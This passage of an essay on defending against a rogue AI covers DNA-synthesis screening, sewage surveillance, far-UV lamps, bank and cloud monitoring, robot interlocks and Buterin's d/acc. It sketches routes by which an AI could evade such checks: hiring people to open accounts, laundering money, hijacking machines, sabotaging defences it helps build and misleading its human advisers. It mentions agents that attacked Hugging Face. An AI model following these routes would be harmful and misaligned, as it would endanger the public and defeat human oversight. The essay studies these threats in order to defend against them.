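One careless supplier can undo much of the benefit, because a customer refused by other suppliers can turn to it. But under the new policy, approved screening tools will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, so there could be a record of the refused orders. Most of the companies involved want stricter rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*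 (2026).

Screening tools also have flaws. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade screening software in computer tests, though they didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. More recently, researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that tools could miss a disguised order by checking its parts separately. Their new algorithm assesses the order as a whole, and it made no mistakes on their test data, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. Real orders will probably be messier than the test data. As with software, defenders will have to keep finding and fixing flaws, and they will need funding to do so.

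### Limiting an outbreak

Other defences work after a pathogen has started to spread, wherever it came from. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything that is becoming more common, including pathogens nobody has seen before. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected gives ten days' more warning than a system that can't detect it until one in 1,000 is infected.

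A well-fitting N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the airborne particles that are hardest to catch. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which usually shine at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damage microbes in the air but barely penetrate human skin. If the air is well mixed, the amount of live pathogen in a room is inversely proportional to how fast something removes or kills it:

amount with lamps / amount without = ventilation / (ventilation + effect of lamps)

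Suppose ventilation replaces a room's air 3 times an hour, and the lamps kill microbes as fast as another 27 air changes an hour would remove them. The lamps then cut the concentration of live microbes in the air to 3/30, or 10 per cent, of its level with ventilation alone. A person whose respirator lets 5 per cent through would breathe in 0.5 per cent of the dose they would get without the lamps or respirator.

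Persuasion and deception don't work on a lamp. But few buildings have these lamps, researchers are still studying the ozone they produce, and they don't stop diseases that spread through food or insects. Respirators help only if people have them and wear them. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which help against natural epidemics too.

### Money and machines

Banks check their customers' identities, but an AI can pay a real person to open an account for it, or trick someone into doing so. Banks also monitor how people use their accounts. An account that receives money from 40 strangers and forwards it within an hour is suspicious whoever owns it. Cloud companies can likewise monitor how customers who rent many AI chips use them. Criminals launder large sums despite such checks, so a capable AI probably could too, but each transfer takes time and may leave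 a record.

To use physical force, an AI needs people who will obey it or machines it can control. Factory robots often work behind fences. Opening the gate or pressing an emergency stop cuts power to the motors through circuits separate from the robot's main program, so an intruder who has rewritten that program still can't keep the motors running. Vehicles and drones are harder to protect because they move among people and may receive new software by radio. Their makers can require two people to approve each update, test it on a few machines first, and fit a manual off switch.

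An AI could also try to build its own robots, but a factory needs parts, electricity and repairs, and for now the people who supply these can refuse. This protection will weaken if factories and their suppliers need fewer workers.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop defences like these faster than technologies that do harm. He calls this "differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes it as his alternative to slowing or pausing AI.

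Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which AI kills everyone. He observes that in this ending, AI has still made it possible to cure cancer, and even ageing, by 2029. People with medicine that advanced would presumably have much better defences against a plague. He therefore asks what would happen if both sides gained AI's powers instead of only the attacker.

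This is a good objection to any scenario in which only the attacker improves. But inventing a defence is much faster than installing it in every school and hospital, as the slow rollout of software patches shows. Buterin accepts that some of his measures may seem unrealistic on a short timeline, but replies that the technology the scenario assumes would make much more possible.

A comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious problem. In the scenario, the most capable AIs are allied with one another and would also invent the defences. They could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor versions. More AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

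Defenders can reduce this risk by choosing defences that people can test for themselves. An engineer can measure a lamp's output without trusting whoever designed it. A new vaccine is harder to judge because trials take months and may miss rare effects. Many of the defences Buterin favours already exist, so people could install them before any AI is able to sabotage them.

Another LessWrong essay, *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, argues that his plan relies on people continuing to choose defensive projects and approve of others who do. This reliance can be fragile, as in the DNA industry. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible suppliers already screen orders, but that safety shouldn't depend on each company putting it before revenue. Laws and public money could make defence less dependent on goodwill.

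### Who notices a combined attack?

Separate defences can each work properly and still miss an attack that crosses between them. Suppose one customer in a million is working for a rogue AI, knowingly or not. A bank, a DNA supplier and a cloud company each notice something odd about the same person, and each oddity is 50 times as likely if that person is working for the AI. One oddity raises the odds to only about 1 in 20,000, which is too low to act on. If the three are independent, together they multiply the odds by

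50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000

The odds are now about 1 to 8, or a probability of 11 per cent. That easily justifies delaying an order and making some phone calls.

Someone first has to combine the three reports. Privacy laws may prevent companies from sharing them, and the AI would probably use a different name with each company. Even a single agency can miss a warning. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

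Many governments already require banks to report suspicious transactions to a central office. If that office also received flagged DNA orders, it could compare the two. A general language model would be useful because the comparison requires broad knowledge, but it would only need to read reports and point out connections. People could then decide whether to hold an order or freeze an account. Ngo's worry about an overseer that controls every other service wouldn't apply, because the model would only advise.

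People should usually have time to decide how to respond, because growing a pathogen or buying parts for robots takes at least days and often much longer. Automatic local rules can handle faster responses, such as disconnecting a hijacked machine. The hardest case is an AI that completes all the slow steps unnoticed and then strikes within minutes. A general defensive agent might react faster, but only if it already had permission to act inside banks, laboratories and power stations. With that access, it could do as much damage as the attack if it went wrong.

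An AI adviser could also mislead the people it advises, either because it has goals of its own or because an intruder has fed it false reports. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could sway its auditors. Officials could consult models from different developers and ask for short answers, but short answers can be persuasive too. It would be safer to require a link to the original record for every claim and have someone other than the decision-maker check those records. People can still ignore a correct warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.
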